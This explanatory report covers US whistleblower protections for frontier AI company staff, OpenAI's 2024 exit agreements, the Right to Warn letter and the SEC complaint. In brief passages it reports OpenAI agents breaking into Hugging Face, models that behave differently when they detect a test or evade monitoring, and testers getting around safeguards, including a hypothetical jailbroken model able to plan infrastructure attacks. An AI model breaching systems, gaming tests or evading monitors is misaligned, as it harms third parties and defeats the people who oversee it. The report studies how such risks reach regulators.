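# Whistleblower protections as a way for governments to learn about frontier AI risks

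## Why would a government need company insiders to tell it about AI risks?

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid the employer to retaliate, which means punishing the worker for the report, for example through dismissal, demotion or lost pay. In the United States, lawmakers passed these laws industry by industry, including for railways, food processing and securities trading. They have recently begun to write them for frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California included whistleblower protections in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI.

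Whistleblower protections appeal to governments as a source of information. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* classifies these laws as an information-gathering power that changes, at low cost, the incentives of people who already have important facts.

### What the companies know

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three things that developers know about their models and outsiders often do not: what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the models did on internal evaluations. An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. The company runs it and largely decides how much of the result to publish. Companies have recently published less. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much developers disclose,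 the average fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. The index also added indicators and companies that year, which may explain some of the drop.

Models used only inside a company are even harder for regulators to observe. Companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the internal versions often have fewer safeguards than the public ones. Some will comply with any request. Outsiders can learn about a released product from user complaints and researchers' tests, but they have no such evidence about an internal model. A regulator therefore cannot reliably tell which systems exist, what they can do, or whether staff follow the company's stated safety rules. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues,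 2026) suggests that developers should disclose some basic facts, such as how long these models run without a human steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Insiders can also tell governments about security breaches and skipped precautions. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece with two co-authors. Koch runs a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral source. But people inside OpenAI seem to have noticed the weakness before the breach. Twenty House Democrats wrote in a letter that two employees had warned executives months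 earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The letter is covered by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. According to the lawmakers, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

### How a government can find out

The most obvious way for a government to learn about AI risks is to require companies to report them. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Kwon and Casper object that the state gets summaries without the underlying test data or logs, has no independent technical means of checking them, and receives incident reports only after the incidents have happened.

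Outside testing can catch what a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. In each case, though, the company had granted the access. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness because it also relies on companies' cooperation. Leading developers promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord's commitments are not legally binding, and President Trump called them "morally binding". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration has since set a deadline of December 31 for hiring the auditors.

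Inspectors with legal powers would not need a company's consent to examine its AI systems. Nuclear plants in the United States have federal inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, but American law has no equivalent for AI companies. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Even with such powers, officials would still depend heavily on companies being candid. Kwon and Casper show why using an earlier federal bill, which would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Officials can only demand material from a company they know is covered, about a system they know exists, and the company holds both pieces of information.

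An employee who has seen the test results can take them to an official without the company's permission, even if the company is dishonest about the results. This distinguishes insiders from the other sources on the list. Victims, too, can speak without permission, as Hugging Face did, but they learn of the danger only when it reaches them. Insiders can also make the other methods work better, because an inspector who receives a tip knows what to ask for.

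Whistleblowing works only if someone recognises a problem, understands that a regulator would care, and accepts the risk to their career. Even then, officials learn about one problem and not about the company's normal operations. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, still expect insiders to be a key source however good the alternatives become. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, even though it oversees one of the country's most closely regulated industries. The comparison somewhat overstates the promise of AI whistleblowing, because securities fraud is a crime with a settled definition and the commission pays for tips.

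### What a whistleblower law has to settle

In every US state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract, statute or court-made rule forbids that reason. A company may therefore lawfully fire an engineer for talking to a regulator unless an exception applies. No general federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Courts in many states bar dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that workers will struggle to predict whether a court would apply that rule, even with a lawyer's help.

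The fear of punishment has some basis. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of them, a range that accounts for cases where the facts were unclear. Retaliation is probably more common in famous cases than in others, so the rate for ordinary workers who report concerns is probably lower.

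A hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold illustrates the five questions that a statute creating an exception has to answer. A routine internal evaluation shows that a new model, once someone has used prompts to get past its safeguards, can plan and execute cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misstates the test results. One of the testers wants to tell the government.

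1. Whom does the law protect? An employee almost certainly. But the tester might work for an outside evaluation firm, or advise the company unpaid, and some statutes leave such people out. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to good drafting, would cover them along with board members, former employees and job applicants.

2. What may the worker report? Some laws cover only breaches of law. Others extend to dangers. For AI this is the most important choice, and the next part of this section takes it up.

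3. How sure must the worker be? Under a "good faith" rule an honest belief is enough. A "reasonable belief" rule adds an outside check: would someone with similar expertise, in the same position, have believed it too? A worker who meets the test keeps the protection even if the fear later proves mistaken. The gap between the two rules could matter a good deal in a field where experts read the same test result differently.

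4. To whom must the report go? The options include a manager, a named government office, a state attorney general and a member of Congress. In the sample that Beri and Baker studied, half of the whistleblowers went first to someone inside the organisation, while over 80 percent of final reports went outside. A law that protected only reports to government would have left half of those people exposed at the first step.

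5. What does the worker get if the company retaliates anyway? Usually the right to sue or to file a complaint with an agency, and to win money or the old job back. Pay at AI companies complicates this. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity (shares or share-like units). A remedy that replaced only salary would miss roughly half the loss. Foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country along with the job.

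A protected disclosure is a report that meets all of a statute's conditions. A tester who has excellent evidence but takes it to the wrong recipient may have no protection.

### Lawbreaking and danger

According to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, most existing protections cover only workers who report violations of law. It is unclear whether the company in the hypothetical has broken any law. Bullock and Arnold think an enterprising prosecutor might successfully bring charges after a disaster, since some American criminal statutes are very broad. But before a disaster, when a warning would be most useful, nobody could be confident that the company had broken the law, so the tester would have to risk their job on an unsettled legal question.

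The alternative is a danger standard, which protects reports of a serious danger to the public even when no one has broken the law. Some laws already use one. Federal employees are protected if they reasonably believe they are revealing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois uses nearly the same words for workers in general, with a good-faith test, and railway workers are protected when they report a "hazardous safety or security condition".

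The main objection is that if the law protected any disclosure about a frontier model, a disgruntled employee could take valuable techniques to a competitor or publish details that help someone misuse the model. The usual answer is to protect reports of danger only when they go to the company itself or to suitable officials. Requiring the danger to be "substantial and specific" also screens out vague fears. But Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that a worker worried about highly speculative future harms will probably fall outside the protection. Many of the harms that worry AI safety researchers are of this kind.

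### Reports, leaks, resignations and open letters

Whistleblower statutes mainly protect reports to an authority, which can carry confidential evidence to somebody with the power to investigate. People also use "whistleblower" for anyone who speaks out against an employer, but a leak to the press is normally not protected, even though it may carry the same evidence. The federal bill that Bullock and Arnold analyse would not cover disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. Public disclosure has been protected at least once. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about planned cuts to flight security. Ganz and Koch therefore overstate when they call such protection unprecedented in the United States, though their caution is fair for private-sector workers.

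Governments do still learn from leaks. For example, when House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, they cited a New York Times report of how executives had replied to the two employees.

An employee who resigns publicly can signal alarm and no longer has a job to lose. But former employees still owe the company confidentiality, so they can tell officials little that officials could check. Open letters have the same limit. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed one calling for a "right to warn" about AI. The letter described a gap in the law rather than a particular danger at a particular company. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity".

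### The case in the California Report

The fullest official argument for protecting AI whistleblowers came a year later. After vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) proposed "trust but verify". It argued that because developers understand their technology best, the state should have them disclose what they know and then make sure that others can check it.

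Whistleblowers can help governments check what AI developers tell them. According to the report, most of what outsiders learn about a developer's practices is what the developer has chosen to disclose, so protected employees can fill in what is missing. To illustrate the danger of relying on industry alone, the report cites ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The case shows that a company can know about a risk and keep quiet. However, the report uses it mostly to make a point about independent risk assessment, and offers no comparable case in which protecting insiders would have changed the outcome.

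In its final report, the Joint California Policy Working Group is cautious about how to design whistleblower protections. It writes that covering contractors would strengthen accountability but would oblige developers to set up more reporting channels. It also notes that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so lawmakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had objected to similar wording in the draft, arguing that if protection depended on a breach of company policy, companies would have a reason to write weak policies. The final report still uses a policy breach as its example but does not make one a condition of protection.

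SB 53 followed three months later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a follow-up study, describes the law as an application of the report's approach. On whistleblowers, though, Bommasani and colleagues had set aside two issues in a footnote to the report, while calling them "essential considerations". These were enforcement and nondisclosure agreements, the contracts that forbid staff to share confidential information. A worker who has signed such a contract may keep quiet even if a court would refuse to enforce it. OpenAI's use of restrictive exit contracts first drew wide attention to AI whistleblowing in 2024.

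## What did the 2024 disputes over OpenAI's exit agreements reveal?

Before May 2024, people who left OpenAI rarely explained why. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's research on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, resigned that month, and his entire first statement was "I resigned." Within days, Piper (2024) gave a reason for this silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI had been giving departing staff an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for life, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity worth millions of dollars.

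OpenAI's exit agreement combined nondisclosure terms with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticizing the company, even based on public facts. A former researcher who had signed it could not safely tell a legislator that OpenAI's published safety plan was weak.

### How OpenAI got the signatures

OpenAI employees receive much of their pay as equity, in units that vest, or become theirs, over time. People in Silicon Valley generally treat vested equity like salary already in the bank. A second Vox story, on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked company documents to explain how OpenAI had made that equity conditional.

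Under the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled OpenAI's staff equity, departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over the old job, and many employers ask for one, so a recruit who read that term had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism. The ban was in the release itself, which staff saw only when they were leaving. OpenAI offered them nothing new for signing. Its "consideration", the contract-law term for what each side gives the other, was letting them keep equity they had already earned.

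In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign their exit papers. One employee asked for another week and was refused. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that failing to sign could affect the employee's equity, adding that "we're just doing things by the book". The company's own papers allowed 60 days, so the seven-day limit looks more like pressure than a legal necessity. A week is a short time to find a lawyer, especially one who understands an unusual equity scheme. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

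One former employee found a lawyer and declined to sign the first version. OpenAI then switched to a different threat. Because the company was private, its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a "tender offer", an occasional sale that the company arranges. In the new papers, OpenAI warned the former employee that if he did not sign, he could not take part in any future tender offer. He would keep his units but might never be able to sell them.

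The incorporation papers also let OpenAI, at its sole discretion, reduce the vested equity of anyone it fired to zero. An employee fired for reporting a danger to a regulator could therefore have lost years of past pay as well as the job. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and Vox documented only threats to do so.

People who signed also promised to keep the agreement secret. Employers' common reason for keeping severance terms confidential, to stop one departing employee from demanding what another received, poorly explains this promise because signers got no extra payment. Whatever the motive, secrecy made the ban more effective. Departing employees could not warn colleagues who had yet to resign, and outsiders, including government officials, could not tell a contented former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet.

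### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Most former employees gave in and signed the exit agreements, according to Vox, though nobody has published a count. The best-known person to refuse is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and forecast AI progress there. He quit in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

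The New York Times, in a story reprinted by the NZ Herald, put Kokotajlo's vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, and TIME later put it at about $2 million. Both figures are estimates, because units in a private company have no market price. In a forum thread where simeon_c had asked whether donors should compensate him, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

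Daniel Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end, since OpenAI promised in May that people who had refused to sign the exit agreement would keep their units. He could not have known that in April, when he was ready to give up most of his savings to remain free to criticise the company, though he wrote in an online thread that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. That freedom was limited. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so he could criticise OpenAI but could not publish its test results or internal messages.

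It is hard to know how much criticism the clause suppressed among those who signed, because some may have had nothing critical to say and others may not have noticed the clause in a long legal document.

### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

OpenAI first responded after Piper's story appeared, saying that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

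Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day, May 18. He acknowledged that the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

The documents make these accounts hard to accept in full. Altman signed the incorporation papers, which included clauses on taking back equity, in April 2023. His signature does not prove that he knew about those clauses, since chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading all of them. That explanation is less plausible for Kwon, who signed a letter with one plain sentence requiring departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their units.

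The accusation came up again in April 2025, when a group of former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, said in a declaration quoted by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov's claim calls for some caution because he was by then working for Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the clause at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes a message the company sent to former employees the next day, promising not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. The company also removed the clause from its standard exit papers and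 released most former staff from it. It did not release those with a "mutual" agreement, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

OpenAI still did not promise that former employees could keep selling their shares in tender offers on equal terms. It told Vox only that they had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. Five senators later asked the company to give up any power to shut critics out of these sales. In its reply, which NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* covered, OpenAI again pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones. It did not answer the request about tender offers and only repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity.

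### The "Right to Warn" letter

The releases let former staff criticise OpenAI, but they did not let anyone reveal confidential evidence. Thirteen people raised that problem on June 4, 2024, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier company to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

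The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.

2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.

3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take their concerns to the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.

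4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The fourth was the most demanding because it would excuse an outright breach of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first. OpenAI said it already had an anonymous integrity hotline, but an internal hotline would not have met the condition, since the signatories wanted regulators and an outside body to be able to receive reports too.

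All four principles were requests, which a company could decline. The signatories also called existing whistleblower law insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the group without charge, said much the same to the New York Times. Their claim was a little too broad, because a company that misled its investors about a danger might break securities law, and an employee could report that.

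The signatories offered very little evidence of a specific danger. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) counted one concrete complaint in the New York Times story that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out. Microsoft denied this when the story ran. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt thin. They might, but outsiders could not tell whether the agreements were hiding a serious danger or there was none to hide.

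In July, employees made the more specific charge that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the employees were right, this was a serious lapse, but it is not evidence that the tests missed something catastrophic. The events of 2024 are good evidence that an AI company could buy the silence of its staff, but not that OpenAI had used that silence to hide a particular catastrophic danger.

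### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's contracts were illegal. To make this complaint, they did not have to prove that OpenAI's models were dangerous.

They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a). Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) says the rule prohibits any person from doing anything to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. "Any person" includes a private company such as OpenAI. The SEC has punished companies for the wording of their contracts. In 2015 it sanctioned KBR, an engineering contractor, over a confidentiality statement that staff had to sign, even though KBR agreed to correct the wording and contact the signatories. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18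 million over agreements that required clients to keep quiet.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
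- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to waive the awards that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers.

For a government that wants early warning, the consent rule is probably the worst of these, because employees who ask permission to talk to an official reveal to the company that they plan to report and roughly what about. The waiver matters too, because an SEC award is one of the few things that can make up for a damaged career. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, told The Washington Post that the agreements also threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities.

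OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The policy may well have said this, but if the complaint was accurate, employees had also signed contracts that appeared to forbid what the policy allowed, and they had to guess which applied.

Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC spokesperson quoted by ThePrint would not comment on whether a submission existed. The SEC is not known to have taken any public action against OpenAI over the agreements. We can infer little about the complaint's merits from this, since the SEC can investigate a company and drop the matter without announcing either step. The SEC was still enforcing the rule in May 2026, when it fined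 Foot Locker, a shoe retailer, over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements for a decade, obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC. His staff spoke to OpenAI's staff twice in July and asked for records. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many times since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities and whether the company had let them, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. He set a deadline of August 15.

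An answer to the middle question would have provided the first hard data on how the consent rule worked in practice, though it would have missed anyone too nervous to ask for consent. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly.

### Could OpenAI have enforced the clauses against a report to government?

A court would almost certainly not have enforced OpenAI's exit agreements against a former employee for reporting a breach of securities law to the government, because a federal rule prohibits using a contract that way. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence in order to report a suspected violation of law. Whistleblower Network News lists it among the laws that the whistleblowers' lawyers thought OpenAI might have broken.

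Neither protection covers a report about a danger that breaks no law. Suppose an employee had warned a federal official that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and no law prohibited the model's release. The employee would have had to rely on general contract law, which offers some decent arguments. Departing employees received nothing new in exchange for their promise and had no fair warning of it when they joined, so a court might have found that no valid contract existed. A court might also have refused, on grounds of public policy, to let a company punish someone for warning the government. But no court is known to have ruled on the clause before OpenAI withdrew it, and a departing employee with seven days to decide could hardly have counted on winning.

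OpenAI might not have needed a court to enforce its exit agreements. To enforce an ordinary non-disparagement clause, a company has to sue its former employee in public and persuade a judge. Because OpenAI controlled the equity, it could have cancelled someone's units, or left that person out of a tender offer, and waited to be sued. The former employee would then have had to pay for lawyers without the money in dispute.

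This is one reason a clause can deter people even if it is void. Someone with $1.7 million in vested equity who thinks there is only a 5 percent chance of losing it still faces an expected loss of $85,000, for a report that may bring them no benefit. If the equity is most of their family's savings, they will probably fear the loss more than that figure suggests.

Uncertainty about what an agreement permits also discourages people from speaking. In the thread about Kokotajlo, one participant observed that people who have signed nondisclosure agreements tend not to work out what the contract allows, and by default share almost nothing about the organisation. When the agreement also forbids any mention of itself, they cannot easily ask a friend or former colleague what it means.

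Companies have little reason to remove a clause just because it is unlawful. Chris Baker, a San Francisco employment lawyer, told the Post that employers have learned that a leak can cost far more than a lawsuit, "so they are willing to take the risk". The penalties are small by comparison. A fine as large as J.P. Morgan's would have been about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's roughly $80 billion value at the time.

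These restrictions work best on staff who do not know their rights, and the SEC complaint suggests that OpenAI's contracts did not inform them. The whistleblowers' lawyers therefore asked the SEC not only to fine OpenAI but also to make it tell every current and former employee that they were entitled to report violations to the agency. Deleting a clause from the template does not help someone who signed the old version and believes it still binds them.

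### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In the summer of 2024, after a public accusation on the forum LessWrong, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since June 1. He also said it would not enforce old clauses against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

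McCandlish expressed regret that some of Anthropic's earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could disclose them. A former employee replied that theirs had clearly prohibited any mention of the agreement. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not denying that it had ever offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Like OpenAI, Anthropic continued to honour mutual non-disparagement agreements.

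The two cases differ in what leavers stood to lose. Severance is usually a few weeks or months of extra pay, so a leaver who turns it down is no worse off than before, whereas OpenAI's leavers could lose what they already had. But the secrecy had the same effect on outsiders in both cases. When a former Anthropic employee voiced no complaints, outsiders couldn't know whether the company had paid for that silence.

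Google has faced a broader claim, from employees who alleged that it used onerous confidentiality agreements to block whistleblowing and other protected activity. Baker won them a $27 million settlement in December 2023, though the settlement was not a finding of fault. Still, OpenAI seems to have been unusual mainly in what it threatened to take away from departing employees, and much less in wanting them to keep quiet.

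Equity can discourage former employees from criticizing a company even when no clause forbids it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, after four months at the company and two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, its main rival. By contrast, former employees who keep their shares lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value, and changing exit agreements will not remove that incentive to stay quiet.

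### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep most of what their staff know confidential, since leaks could help competitors or people who want to misuse a model. The Right to Warn signatories accepted this and wrote that people who report concerns should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

Non-disparagement clauses in ordinary severance deals have some justification. Employees who lose their jobs often know only part of the reason, and the company may be unable to give its side in public without exposing a colleague or inviting a lawsuit. So it offers employees money in exchange for not criticizing it, and they can accept or decline.

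OpenAI's agreement went well beyond what either argument supports. It banned even criticism based on public facts, which reveal no secrets to competitors, and offered employees their own earnings in exchange. The consent rule in the SEC complaint is just as hard to defend, because an employee can give information to an official in confidence without revealing it to a rival. The case for ordinary nondisclosure agreements is much stronger, and OpenAI's remained in place after May 2024. An employee who wanted to show a government official an alarming test result still had to find a law that overrode the agreement they had signed when they joined.

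## What could an AI employee safely report under older US law?

Before SB 53, an AI employee with an alarming test result had to rely on general whistleblower laws, which Congress and California wrote with stock fraud, government contracts and ordinary lawbreaking in mind. Those laws remain in force, and in many states an AI employee still has little other protection. All of them use the "reasonable belief" test, but they differ on the other four questions.

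| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | After retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Almost anyone, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release | Complaint to a federal watchdog office |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Labor Department complaint within 180 days; old job, back pay, legal costs |
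| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of any company who have reported to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | Federal lawsuit, generally within six years; old job, double back pay, legal costs |
| Federal contractor statutes | Employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; waste or lawbreaking on a federal contract | Congress, an inspector general, contract officials, law enforcement, a court or an internal investigator | Inspector general complaint within three years, then a lawsuit |
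| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Breaches of any local, state or federal law | Any government agency, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Lawsuit; penalty of up to $10,000 per violation |

Only people who work for the government or its contractors can safely report something just because it is dangerous. Everyone else has to point to a law that the company may have broken.

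The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees, not staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. The US government testers who found ways around those companies' safeguards are federal employees, so if one of them thought that superiors were ignoring a dangerous result, the Act would protect a report about it.

### Misleading investors about safety

In the cyberattack hypothetical, the company publicly misstated its test results. If investors relied on that statement, the tester could report it as securities fraud. The tester would need to reasonably believe that the company had misrepresented something investors cared about, but would not have to show that releasing the model broke any rule.

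Two federal laws might protect that report. One is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. Its whistleblower provision, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers listed companies and any subsidiary whose finances appear in the parent's accounts. OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles the complaints, says the provision is meant to protect employees who report fraud and rule-breaking that can harm investors. Google DeepMind's American staff had this protection in 2024 because its parent, Alphabet, is listed, but OpenAI's staff did not because their company was private.

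The Sarbanes-Oxley list also includes wire fraud, which covers almost any scheme to cheat people out of money or property by electronic communication. Lying to a bank about a model's safety to win its business might qualify. But courts and the Labor Department's review board have disagreed about whether the fraud must also harm shareholders.

The whistleblower section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, bars any "employer" from retaliating, so it protects employees of private companies as well as public ones. Private companies can break securities law because they also sell shares to investors. But the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and for years courts disagreed about whether an employee who had told only a manager counted as one.

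In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's whistleblower protections cover only people who report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property investment company, said the company fired him in 2014 shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not gone to the SEC. Two lower courts let his claim proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him on February 21, 2018, as the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Justices Say Dodd-Frank’s Whistleblower Protections Cover Only Those Who Report to SEC* recounts. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the Act's ban on retaliation must be read together with its definition of a whistleblower, according to the ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers.

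Staff at listed companies who report internally can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they complain to the Labor Department in time, as Akin Gump notes in *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*, but staff at private companies cannot. If an engineer at a private AI company tells a manager that the company is deceiving investors, and the manager fires the engineer the same afternoon, neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank applies. This gap is serious because half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first went to someone inside their organization.

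An employee can get around the problem by filing with the SEC before telling their manager. The Supreme Court accepted that Dodd-Frank then protects the internal report as well. Few engineers would think of this without a lawyer, and it gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before the company has had any chance to fix the issue. The rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on bars the company from using a contract to block the SEC filing.

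### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so Sarbanes-Oxley now covers its staff. An employee who tells a supervisor that the company is misleading investors about safety has federal protection from that moment. Anthropic cannot have employees sign away this protection in advance or make them take such disputes to private arbitration.

Going public also gave employees many more official statements to check against what they know. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, describes several in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), an article about Anthropic's prospectus, the document that sets out a company's business and risks for investors. He writes that the prospectus opens with a founders' letter about how Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards. If the safety team had considered those safeguards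 inadequate, the letter might have misled investors, and an employee who knew this could report it.

The prospectus also contains many warnings. Anthropic told investors that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover all deployments, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning that the company's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". These disclosures make it harder for an employee to allege that the company defrauded investors by hiding such risks.

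However, warning investors that a harm could happen does not excuse a company from disclosing that it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet over filings that described privacy failures as a possibility, because the investors alleged that the company already knew of one. By the same logic, an Anthropic employee who knew that a model had evaded monitoring in a specific and serious way might have something to report, even though the prospectus mentions gaps in monitoring.

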